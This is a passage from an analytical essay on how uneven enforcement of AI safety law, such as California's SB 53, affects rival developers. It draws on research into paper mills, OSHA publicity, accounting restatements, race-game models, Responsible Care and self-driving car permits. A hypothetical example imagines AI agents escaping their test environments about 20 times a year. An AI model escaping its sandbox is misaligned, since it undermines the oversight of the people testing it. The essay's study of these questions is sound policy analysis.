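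An enforcer that does not act can limit the damage by explaining why. When California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, developers could check this against the statute, and they learned mostly about a gap in the law. If the officials had said they were too busy, developers would have learned that the risk of a penalty was low. Developers learn very little from a vague assurance that an office takes every complaint seriously, because committed and uncommitted enforcers would both give it.

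The example also assumes that rivals expect the same treatment as the firm they are watching. Uneven enforcement undermines that assumption. If a developer thinks a competitor escaped punishment because of political connections that the developer lacks, it has no reason to lower its estimate of its own risk of punishment. It learns only that the competitor can save $300,000 by skipping the test. Similarly, a developer might attribute California's suit against OpenAI to the company's restructuring agreement with the state or to its alleged stonewalling, and respond by answering its own subpoenas more fully without changing its testing.

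### What penalties do to other firms

Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills provides some of the best evidence that firms watch one another. It uses the monthly reports on two common water pollutants that 217 large mills, in 23 regulatory jurisdictions, filed between 1990 and 1996. A little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. There were 423 recorded violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

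After a fine, mills in the same state were on average 64% less likely to commit a violation over the next year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and including its extra improvement raised the statewide reduction only to 67%. Almost all of the benefit was therefore general deterrence, which earlier studies had missed because they looked only at the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill.

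A fine of $48,000 is small for an industry with such large plants. It could still change behaviour, perhaps partly because a fine also brings bad publicity and a more suspicious regulator, and probably partly because fines were so unusual. In the example of the AI developer, suppose rivals start out only 10% confident that the enforcer is committed. They put the risk of a penalty at 17% and break the rule. One penalty on a competitor raises the perceived risk to 43%, which is enough to make them comply. If AI developers reason in a similar way, the first penalty under SB 53 could have a far larger effect than its size would suggest.

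The true effect on the mills may have been smaller than 64%. The estimate rests on two dozen fines from eight jurisdictions. A fine always follows a violation, so the months before it are bound to look worse than average, and some of the later improvement may just be a return to normal. The mills also reported their own pollution, and a mill that fears a fine has more reason to under-report. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. In the second year the estimated effect fell to 27% and was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

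The mills could also easily compare themselves with the one that had been caught, because each had a permit with a numeric limit. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a penalty against one may leave the others unsure whether they are doing what it was penalized for.

Publicity about a penalty can have an effect separate from the fine. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases whenever its penalties against an employer passed a cut-off, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. Where the cut-off was $40,000, an employer with a $39,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the second got a press release. The labour economist Matthew Johnson used this difference in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure how publicity about one workplace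 affected others nearby. According to an earlier version of the paper (Johnson 2017), OSHA had told only its own staff about the cut-off, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it.

An OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within about three miles. By comparison, research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that a typical inspection cut later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Bad press about a neighbour therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection did. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release, though he said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that this figure depended on some assumptions. He also said that OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of other facilities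 in the same industry within 31 miles after a release.

OSHA sees violations only at the workplaces it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it chooses. Johnson works through this in an appendix. The finding that injuries also fell makes the problem less worrying, because injuries are a more direct sign of workplace safety.

The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions. Managers elsewhere presumably learned just as much about OSHA from the news, but their compliance did not improve. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage over employers, and that unions help them use it. If so, employers were responding more to their own staff than to the regulator. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that publicity works best where somebody can act on it. At a frontier AI developer, that might be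 the researchers, who are hard to replace, or business customers worried about their own security.

Rivals can learn from a penalty only if their managers hear about it. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight serious pollution cases that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in the second half of 2000. They then conducted a telephone survey of the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall a fine against some company, and 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point prompted them to act. Usually they had reviewed their existing programme, but about a third had installed new equipment.

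Respondents knew little about penalties. The median respondent could think of eight fines nationwide over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those who guessed the fine in the case from their own industry, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

The survey also raises a problem for Becker's account. People who knew about more penalties did not generally think the risk was higher, and those who did think so were no more likely to have taken action. Thornton and colleagues concluded that, for firms that already intend to comply, penalties mainly remind managers to check that their procedures are working and reassure them that competitors who cut corners get caught. If that is right, an enforcer that spares an obvious offender takes away this reassurance even from companies that never calculate the odds. That could matter for precautions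 that no law requires.

The survey can't show why the firms acted. Researchers asked whether firms had ever responded to a penalty elsewhere, but measured their view of the risk only at the time of the call. A manager who was alarmed by a case in 1995 and fixed the problem might have felt safe by the time the researchers called.

The study is also a poor guide to how much AI developers hear about enforcement against their rivals. About 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees, whereas a frontier developer has a legal department and only a handful of competitors to follow. Thornton and colleagues pointed out that serious environmental enforcement in the US was already more than 25 years old, so most firms assumed the threat was real. They thought individual cases might matter more in the early years of a regulatory programme, the stage AI law is at now.

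### What happens after a firm is spared

The effect of sparing a firm is much harder to study, because decisions not to act, unlike fines, often leave no record. Researchers can get around this problem in accounting. When a company discovers that its published accounts were wrong, it issues a public correction called a restatement, and anyone can see whether the authorities respond.

*Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) examines whether companies began to manipulate their accounts after others in the same industry or metropolitan area restated theirs. It covers 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008, excluding cases in which the company had understated its income. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action against only 291 of these companies.

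The study used timing to separate imitation from coincidence. On average, 2.6 years passed between the start of the misreporting and the restatement. A competitor that began manipulating its accounts during those years was probably under the same economic pressures or had heard something privately. If it began after the restatement was announced, it might have been copying.

Between 1997 and 1999, a company was about 15% more likely to start misstating its accounts if its industry had a relatively high rate of recent restatements (the 75th percentile) than if the rate was low (the 25th). Between 2000 and 2002, it was 11% more likely. These effects are modest because only about 2.4% of companies started in an average year, and a 15% increase raises that to roughly 2.8%. The pattern disappeared between 2003 and 2005, just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on corporate accounts.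 It returned between 2006 and 2008 within industries, but not within metropolitan areas.

Imitators tended to manipulate the same kind of account as the company that had restated, so they may have learned from the restatement how to manipulate earnings as well as how risky it was. The researchers also found more imitation after restatements by larger companies. In one of their examples, which CFO reported, the healthcare provider America Service Group revealed almost $2.5 million of manipulation over five years. Within two and a half months, three other firms in its industry began to manipulate their earnings.

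Kedia and colleagues also concluded that misconduct did not spread when the SEC or a shareholder lawsuit had disciplined the first company. Of the study's findings, this one bears most directly on uneven enforcement, but the data are too thin to show that discipline stopped the spread. They found statistically significant imitation within industries after restatements that drew no SEC action, and none after restatements that did. But few companies faced SEC action, only 40 in the first three years, so the estimates for them were extremely imprecise. For 1997 to 1999, the estimated effect was larger after SEC action (a coefficient of 29.5, against 12.7 without it). For 2000 to 2002, the two were close, at 4.3 and 5.4.

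Some of the companies the SEC left alone probably also deserved no penalty. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that a company and the SEC can argue for months or years over whether an accounting practice was misconduct or a harmless innovation, and some of the restating companies had probably made honest mistakes. Rivals who believed a company had made an honest mistake would have learned little from the SEC's inaction, just as an AI developer's rivals learn little when it is spared but may have been innocent.

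A later study casts doubt on the contagion. In *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026) reproduced the original results but found that they depended on how Kedia and colleagues had measured their main variables. Using measures with less error, they found that competitors had mostly been manipulating their accounts at the same time as the company that restated. After the restatement, competitors' reporting became less aggressive, particularly at the firms that had been most aggressive before.

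This counts heavily against the idea that sparing one company leads others to misbehave. Most restatements in the original sample drew no action from the SEC, so if inaction encouraged imitation, it should have shown up in accounting. Perhaps pressure from investors discouraged it instead. Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that a restatement also lowered the share prices of competitors that had not restated, apparently because investors began to doubt their accounts too. Those competitors have good reason to clean up their books whatever the SEC does.

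AI developers have no exact equivalent. Investors care about false accounts because they lose money on them, but they may not lose anything when a developer skips a safety test. Leaving a breach unpunished could therefore do more harm in AI than in accounting. This is only a conjecture, and the accounting evidence no longer gives it much support.

### When an enforcer stands down

An enforcer can also lower the perceived risk of punishment for every firm at once. On March 26, 2020, the EPA announced that it "does not expect to seek penalties for noncompliance" resulting from the COVID-19 pandemic (quoted in *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*). The policy dealt mainly with routine monitoring and reporting, but Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*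 notes that the agency also hinted at leniency for companies that exceeded their pollution limits.

This was a general withdrawal of enforcement rather than uneven enforcement, but it is still a useful test of Becker's inequality. The EPA had told companies its intentions, so they did not have to guess them from its treatment of other firms.

*The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico, 2020) compares counties with six or more industrial sites on the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, a register of facilities that must report their toxic emissions, with counties that had fewer. If the announcement made companies pollute more, air pollution should have risen in the more industrial counties relative to the others. The paper reports an average relative increase of 11.8%. It also links the extra pollution to a 53% rise in COVID-19 cases, where an earlier version reported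 39%. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, dismissed the research.

The pollution figure matters more here than the health figures, and it fits Becker's prediction. But the country was shutting down in the same weeks, and traffic fell sharply. Counties with little industry probably got more of their pollution from traffic, so their air may have improved more for that reason alone, which would make the industrial counties look worse by comparison. Persico took account of stay-at-home orders, social distancing and the weather, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

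The research relied on air sensors rather than companies' own reports. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* describes a drop in reports after the announcement, so the companies' figures could have made the air look cleaner than it was. California's confidential AI incident reports have the same weakness. If developers stopped fearing penalties, the state might receive fewer reports even as incidents increased.

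EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*, an analysis of the EPA's compliance records, found that few facilities formally claimed the pandemic exemption. So if the announcement did increase pollution, it may have done so mostly by persuading companies that nobody was monitoring them.

### Questions for judging an industry

The dispute over accounting came down to when companies started to misbehave, and the argument about the EPA to what else was happening that spring. Similar problems arise in any industry where people say that an enforcer's leniency towards one firm weakened the standards of the others. Five questions help to sort the good cases from the bad:

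- What did the rule require? If the conduct was arguably legal, the enforcer may have spared nobody.
- Whom did the enforcer spare, and whom did it treat differently? If the enforcer ignored everybody, the case is one of general withdrawal, like the EPA's.
- Could rivals see it? They need to have known about both the apparent breach and the lack of a response. A confidential warning might change the conduct of the firm that receives it while its competitors go on believing that it got away with everything.
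- What did rivals do before and after? A safety practice that was already in decline before the enforcer looked away can't have declined for that reason. Dates matter a great deal here, as do records that the companies did not write themselves.
- What else could explain the change? Competition, a new product, a change of government or a shortage of money might all lead several firms to cut the same corner at once. The most convincing evidence would come from similar firms that had the same pressures but answered to a different enforcer.

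## Why a firm's voluntary safety practice depends on its rivals

Becker's inequality applies only to measures that the law requires. Dropping a voluntary practice carries no legal penalty, so the perceived risk of a penalty should not affect whether a company keeps it. Enforcement can still matter if the company engages in *conditional cooperation*, which means keeping a costly practice only as long as enough of its competitors do.

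Suppose an AI developer has outside experts test each new model for two weeks before release, although no law requires this. A competitor then skips a different test, which the law does require, and the enforcer takes no action. The developer's legal duties have not changed, but it now has several reasons to reconsider the outside testing.

### From an unpunished breach to a voluntary practice

Competition is the most obvious reason a firm's voluntary safety practice depends on its rivals. A competitor that skips legally required tests without being penalized saves money and can release its model sooner. If a developer that has followed the law wants to catch up, cutting its voluntary tests carries the least legal risk, because cutting a required test could still bring a penalty. A failure to enforce the law could therefore weaken voluntary practices before it weakens compliance with the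 law itself.

Managers may also change their minds about what is normal. Thornton and colleagues describe the reassurance that firms which cut corners get caught. Without it, a safety manager who tells the board that every serious developer pays for outside testing has a weaker case.

Companies often regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. Jennifer Nash found that US trade associations had environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought were unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. If officials don't enforce existing laws, executives may decide that stricter ones are unlikely and that they don't need to regulate themselves to avoid them. But a public failure can make a stricter law more likely. The Hugging Face break-in led to calls for a tougher law in California, including from OpenAI.

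Disclosing incidents puts a firm at a disadvantage when enforcement reaches only the firms that disclose them. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year in which an agent gets out of its test environment. One monitors its agents closely, finds 18 of the incidents and publishes them all. The other finds four and publishes none. If enforcers know only about published incidents, and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to an investigation, the open developer has a 60% chance of at least one investigation during the year, while the secretive developer has no chance of one. Any investigation will therefore be of the more careful company, even though officials treat every incident they know about in the same way.

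If no law requires the monitoring or the publication, the open developer can legally reduce its risk. Publishing only nine incidents would cut the chance of an investigation to 37%. Monitoring its agents less closely would also lower the risk, and would leave fewer awkward records. Competitors watching the case can draw the same conclusion, as they might from California's suit against OpenAI. Disclosure also has advantages, because a hidden incident looks much worse when it comes out and some enforcers give credit for self-reporting.

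### How one departure can spread

Suppose five developers pay for outside testing. One of them, a prominent company, promised the tests in its safety framework, so SB 53 requires it to carry them out. It stops anyway, and California's attorney general does nothing. The other four made no such promise and can stop whenever they like.

Each of the four will continue only if enough other developers do. One needs at least one other, and the rest need at least two, three and four. After the prominent company leaves, each of the four has only three others, so the developer that needs four stops. Each of the remaining three then has two others, so the one that needs three stops. That leaves two developers with one other each, so the one that needs two stops. The last developer needs one other and has none, so it stops as well.

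If the four had needed one, one, two and two others, none of them would have stopped.

| Others that each of the four needs | What happens after the prominent company stops | Still testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | All four stop, one after another | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | Nobody else stops | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | Nobody else stops | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 4 | One more developer stops | 3 |

The average requirement is 2.5 other developers both in the group that collapses and in the group with requirements of two, two, three and three. The groups differ only in how the requirements are spread. The practice collapses when each departure is just enough to push out the next developer, and a small change can prevent this. If the most demanding developer in the collapsing group had needed three others instead of four, all four developers would have kept testing.

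An enforcer might also be able to reverse the collapse. If the attorney general forced the prominent company to resume its tests, the developer that tests only if at least one other does would resume too, then the one that needs two others, and so on until all five were testing again. This assumes that restarting is as easy as continuing, which is doubtful if a company has disbanded its testing team. It also assumes that developers give every competitor equal weight, but a developer probably cares more about the company just ahead of it than about one far behind.

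Executives may not know their own thresholds, let alone their competitors'. But some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to what their opponents do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe play moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more in each round. It also raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

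Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played between the groups with a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, although they had expected safer play at the higher risk. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the opponent had done so, other things being equal. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

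These results came from an exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need replication. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, a Safe player earns 1.0 against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earns 2.4 and 2.0. Switching to Unsafe adds 1.4 to the round's earnings whatever the opponent does, so those earnings can't explain why participants followed their opponents into Unsafe play. These participants must have been thinking about the final prize or reacting to the opponent for some other reason. *Humans Are More Diverse* also extended the game to more than two companies, with language models as the players, but the models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor stand-ins for company managers.

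### Pledges that carry a penalty

A company that fears being the only careful one might make a safety pledge with its competitors if someone punishes those who break it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of such pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a prize of 10,000. They also share market earnings of 4 per round, so the prize matters far more. Safe development costs 1 per round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, s, but a developer that wins this way has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing all its gains.

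Whether the two developers play safe or unsafe, they split the prize if they do the same thing. Two unsafe developers finish s times faster, but each keeps its gains only with probability 1 − r. Leaving aside the small costs and earnings along the way, they would both do better to be safe when

(1 − r) × s < 1

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this holds whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%.

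A developer that doesn't know what its competitor will do faces a different calculation. An unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. Against a competitor that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer can expect a quarter of the prize (half of it half the time), and an unsafe developer three quarters, before allowing for speed and disaster. Safety is then the better choice only when

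3 × (1 − r) × s < 1

which requires a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would gain if both were safe, but developers in the model copy whoever has done better and end up unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe before the race. The pledge binds only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment, but developers willing to pledge also take risks when racing against it, so it can't exploit their caution. This is conditional cooperation, and some AI companies have put similar clauses in their safety frameworks.

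In the model, pledges backed by punishment greatly reduced unsafe development in the range where developers needed that reduction. They still let developers take risks when the danger was low, which punishing all unsafe development sometimes prevented. But the punishment had to be effective. When punishing a competitor slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers made pledges and broke them.

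SB 53 resembles this arrangement in that a developer decides what to promise and the attorney general can then hold it to the promise. The institution in the model, however, punishes every broken pledge. Its penalty slows a cheat from speed 1.5 to 0.5, behind its honest competitor. Han and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5, which would only bring the cheat level with the competitor, and the pledges worked less well. An institution that imposed the full penalty in half the rounds would also slow a cheat by 0.5 on average. Irregular enforcement might therefore weaken a pledge about as much as halving the penalty, although Han and colleagues did not test this.

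Punishment by competitors is less realistic. A company can criticise a rival publicly, but it can't legally slow the rival's research, and an agreement among companies to punish one of them could break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that even working together on safety might attract antitrust scrutiny. AI companies therefore depend more on an outside enforcer than the developers in the model do.

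### What newer models add

Companies may restrain themselves without a regulator if a disaster would ruin all of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race, pause or do anything in between, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

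When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at a chosen point to let safety research or its competitor catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms could settle into either pattern. An unpunished breach might matter most here, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, but in one version of the model, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

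Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. This problem could get worse if a developer stops publishing details of its internal models to avoid legal trouble, since its competitors would be less able to tell whether it is showing restraint.

Other recent models include regulation. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of developers and users, strong punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even take over. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. A legal minimum has no effect if it is no higher than the level firms already reach, and one that is too strict may drive a supplier out of the market. *Coordinated incentives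 in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulated companies, users and regulators from 64 starting positions and found that the best outcome required balancing penalties and rewards.

None of this research directly tests uneven enforcement. Han and colleagues assume that the institution punishes every broken pledge, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* assumes perfect enforcement, and Fudenberg and Koh have no regulator. A model of uneven enforcement would need an enforcer that might punish only one of two similar firms, and firms that draw conclusions from that choice. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such research, lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future work.

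The models also can't show how large any effect would be in practice, because nobody knows the real values of the risks and rewards. Some of their assumptions are hard to accept for frontier AI. Han and colleagues judge what is best by the developers' own payoffs, so with a speed of 1.5 they treat a 30% risk of disaster as worth taking. That makes sense if a disaster means a failed product, but not if it kills thousands of people. Competition is also only one reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two others, impatience for profits and indifference to the danger to other people. A developer with no competitors could still cut its safety tests for either reason.

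### The chemical industry's experience

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation on a large scale. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the entire industry's reputation. The industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the years that researchers first studied, the association never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

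King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, with each plant's emissions weighted by toxicity. Companies that joined were dirtier than others of similar size in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and perhaps more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the study does not show that the programme made pollution worse.

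The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, mainly among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more cautiously or accurately. In that case, an enforcer relying on the reported figures could have pursued the more honest companies.

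The programme may have been better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. That estimate is valid only if regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents solely by pushing companies to join. This is questionable, because a company under such pressure might repair its plants whether or not it joined. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

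A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant, kill its workers and lead to lawsuits. But much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. This may explain why a programme without penalties seems to have done more about accidents than about pollution, though differences in the studies' methods and periods could also account for it.

From 2005 the programme required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 plants over 15 years and found that the change had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. If membership had already prevented many accidents,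 certification may have had less left to improve. Even so, these results give little reason to expect that audits alone will make AI companies keep their promises. Certification mainly supplies informed outsiders, and King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation may also need penalties.

Nuclear power companies, like chemical companies, set up their own body after an accident, but theirs, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Members knew that ignoring the Institute could get them into trouble with the regulator. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, whereas regulation had softened competition among nuclear operators.

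Government inspectors also seem to have rewarded companies for belonging to Responsible Care. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are a good measure of favour because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall. Still, if joining a programme brings lighter treatment regardless of results, companies have a reason to join but less reason to do the safety work it calls for.

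Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to do so. The first finding supports the idea that rivals matter, since a company is probably more willing to pay to keep its promise if it thinks others can't quietly break theirs.

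Facilities were also more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat of penalties. Companies that volunteer without a threat may simply be keener to improve, so this finding doesn't necessarily count against tough enforcement. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can help but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### What can sustain a practice without an enforcer

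A company may keep a safety practice that all its competitors have dropped. If it dropped the practice too, business customers might refuse to buy its model, its insurer might charge more, or its researchers might threaten to leave. The prospect of paying damages can have the same effect, and private plaintiffs don't have to wait for an attorney general to act. In the threshold example, such a company would keep testing even if no others did, and its presence could stop a collapse. If the developer that would test only when at least one other did had instead needed none, it would have kept testing alone.

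Customers and staff can respond only to what they know. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a possible substitute for missing regulation, in which news media investigate developers and tell users which ones are safe. This seems more feasible for published safety reports than for a company's internal tests, which outsiders can't see. A developer's own employees are the most likely to notice when it quietly shortens its tests, but they also need the power to act, which unions had in Matthew Johnson's study of workplace safety.

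Companies also have an interest in one another's safety. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm increased after a major crisis. It cites earlier research in which a drug recall by one manufacturer lowered the combined share price of 50 competitors by 1%. A serious accident at one AI developer could similarly frighten customers away from the others or lead to stricter laws for all of them.

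However, a shared reputation gives any single company only a weak reason to spend money. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from a failure to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. An industry can also improve its reputation without becoming much safer. Barnett and King found that accidents did less harm to other chemical companies after Responsible Care began, but King and Lenox found no sign that its members had cut their emissions faster than other companies.

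The safety practices of AI companies probably differ in how much they depend on what competitors do. A developer that protects its model weights from theft is guarding its most valuable property, and would be foolish to stop because a competitor did. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects other people. Customers can't easily see whether a company has done this testing well, and a competitor that skips it may release its model sooner, so this kind of practice is the most likely to weaken when another company's breach goes unpunished.

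## The evidence from autonomous vehicles

California has regulated self-driving cars since 2014. For much of that time, as the whole industry knows, Tesla has sold a driving system outside the permit rules that its competitors follow. If sparing one firm weakens the safety practices of the others, the effect should be visible here.

### Permits and automation levels

Carmakers describe automation with a scale from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road at all times and is legally the driver. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person has to take over only when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human help within set limits, such as a mapped city, and a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

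California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treats cars at automation Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous. A company needs one permit to test such cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. To carry paying passengers, it also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed CPUC ruling, explains that under existing rules that authority lapses automatically if the DMV suspends the vehicle permit.

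Permit holders must report their testing to the state. Until 2026, they filed an annual report of their test miles and of every "disengagement", when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The reporting requirement doesn't cover tests of systems below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A company that can describe its system as Level 2 therefore doesn't have to report this information.

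A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with an attentive owner can look identical to a bystander. SAE's standard distinguishes them largely by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, which gives the manufacturer considerable influence over how the car is classified.

### Uber leaves for Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos. An employee sat behind the wheel of each car. About 20 other companies had testing permits, but Uber did not. Uber argued that its cars needed constant human monitoring and so were not autonomous under California law. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, complained that the state was applying its rules unevenly, since Tesla owners could use Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, without a permit.

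The DMV disagreed, and a week after the launch it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company and mocked California's bureaucracy.

Levandowski's complaint is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets, because a company defended its conduct by pointing to a rival that the enforcer had left alone. But Uber had built its taxi business by launching first and arguing with regulators later, so it would quite possibly have skipped the permit anyway. The quick penalty also had some effect, because Uber applied for a California permit and received one in March 2017.

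By then Uber was also testing in Arizona, which didn't require a permit like California's. On March 18, 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. It also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. California's permit might not have prevented the crash, since trained drivers can also be distracted by their phones.

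Toyota and Nvidia suspended their own tests on public roads within days of the pedestrian's death, though no regulator had ordered them to. The death made Uber's competitors more cautious, at least briefly, which fits the earlier finding that one chemical company's accident damages the others.

### Tesla's Level 2 system

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, a system that can follow a route through city streets. Tesla told the DMV that the system was Level 2. *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aaj News, reported that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year running, and only 562 since 2016. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, logged more than 13 million and obtained seven regulatory approvals between 2014 and 2023,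 when it received permission to charge for driverless rides.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman (2021) argued that the system's real capabilities put it at Level 3 or 4. If they were right, Tesla was breaking California's rules by letting customers test it on public roads. They wanted Tesla and the DMV to work together to qualify those customers as test drivers. The DMV's treatment of Uber supports their argument, since the agency did not count Uber's prototypes as Level 2 cars just because a person sat behind the wheel.

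Tesla answers that its customers decide when to switch the system on and remain the drivers throughout. This is a reasonable reading of Level 2, since a system that needs constant supervision doesn't reach Level 3 just because its owners are tempted to stop supervising it. Some owners use it a lot, but TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* notes that the person behind the wheel is still responsible at all times. However, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has for years sold the product as a car that would eventually drive itself. That counts against him under a standard that looks at what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

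The argument about levels may be unwinnable, and Widen and Koopman later proposed abandoning it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022), they suggested that the law should distinguish test platforms from production vehicles instead of using SAE's scale. A customer trying out unfinished software might then count as a tester, whatever level the manufacturer had chosen.

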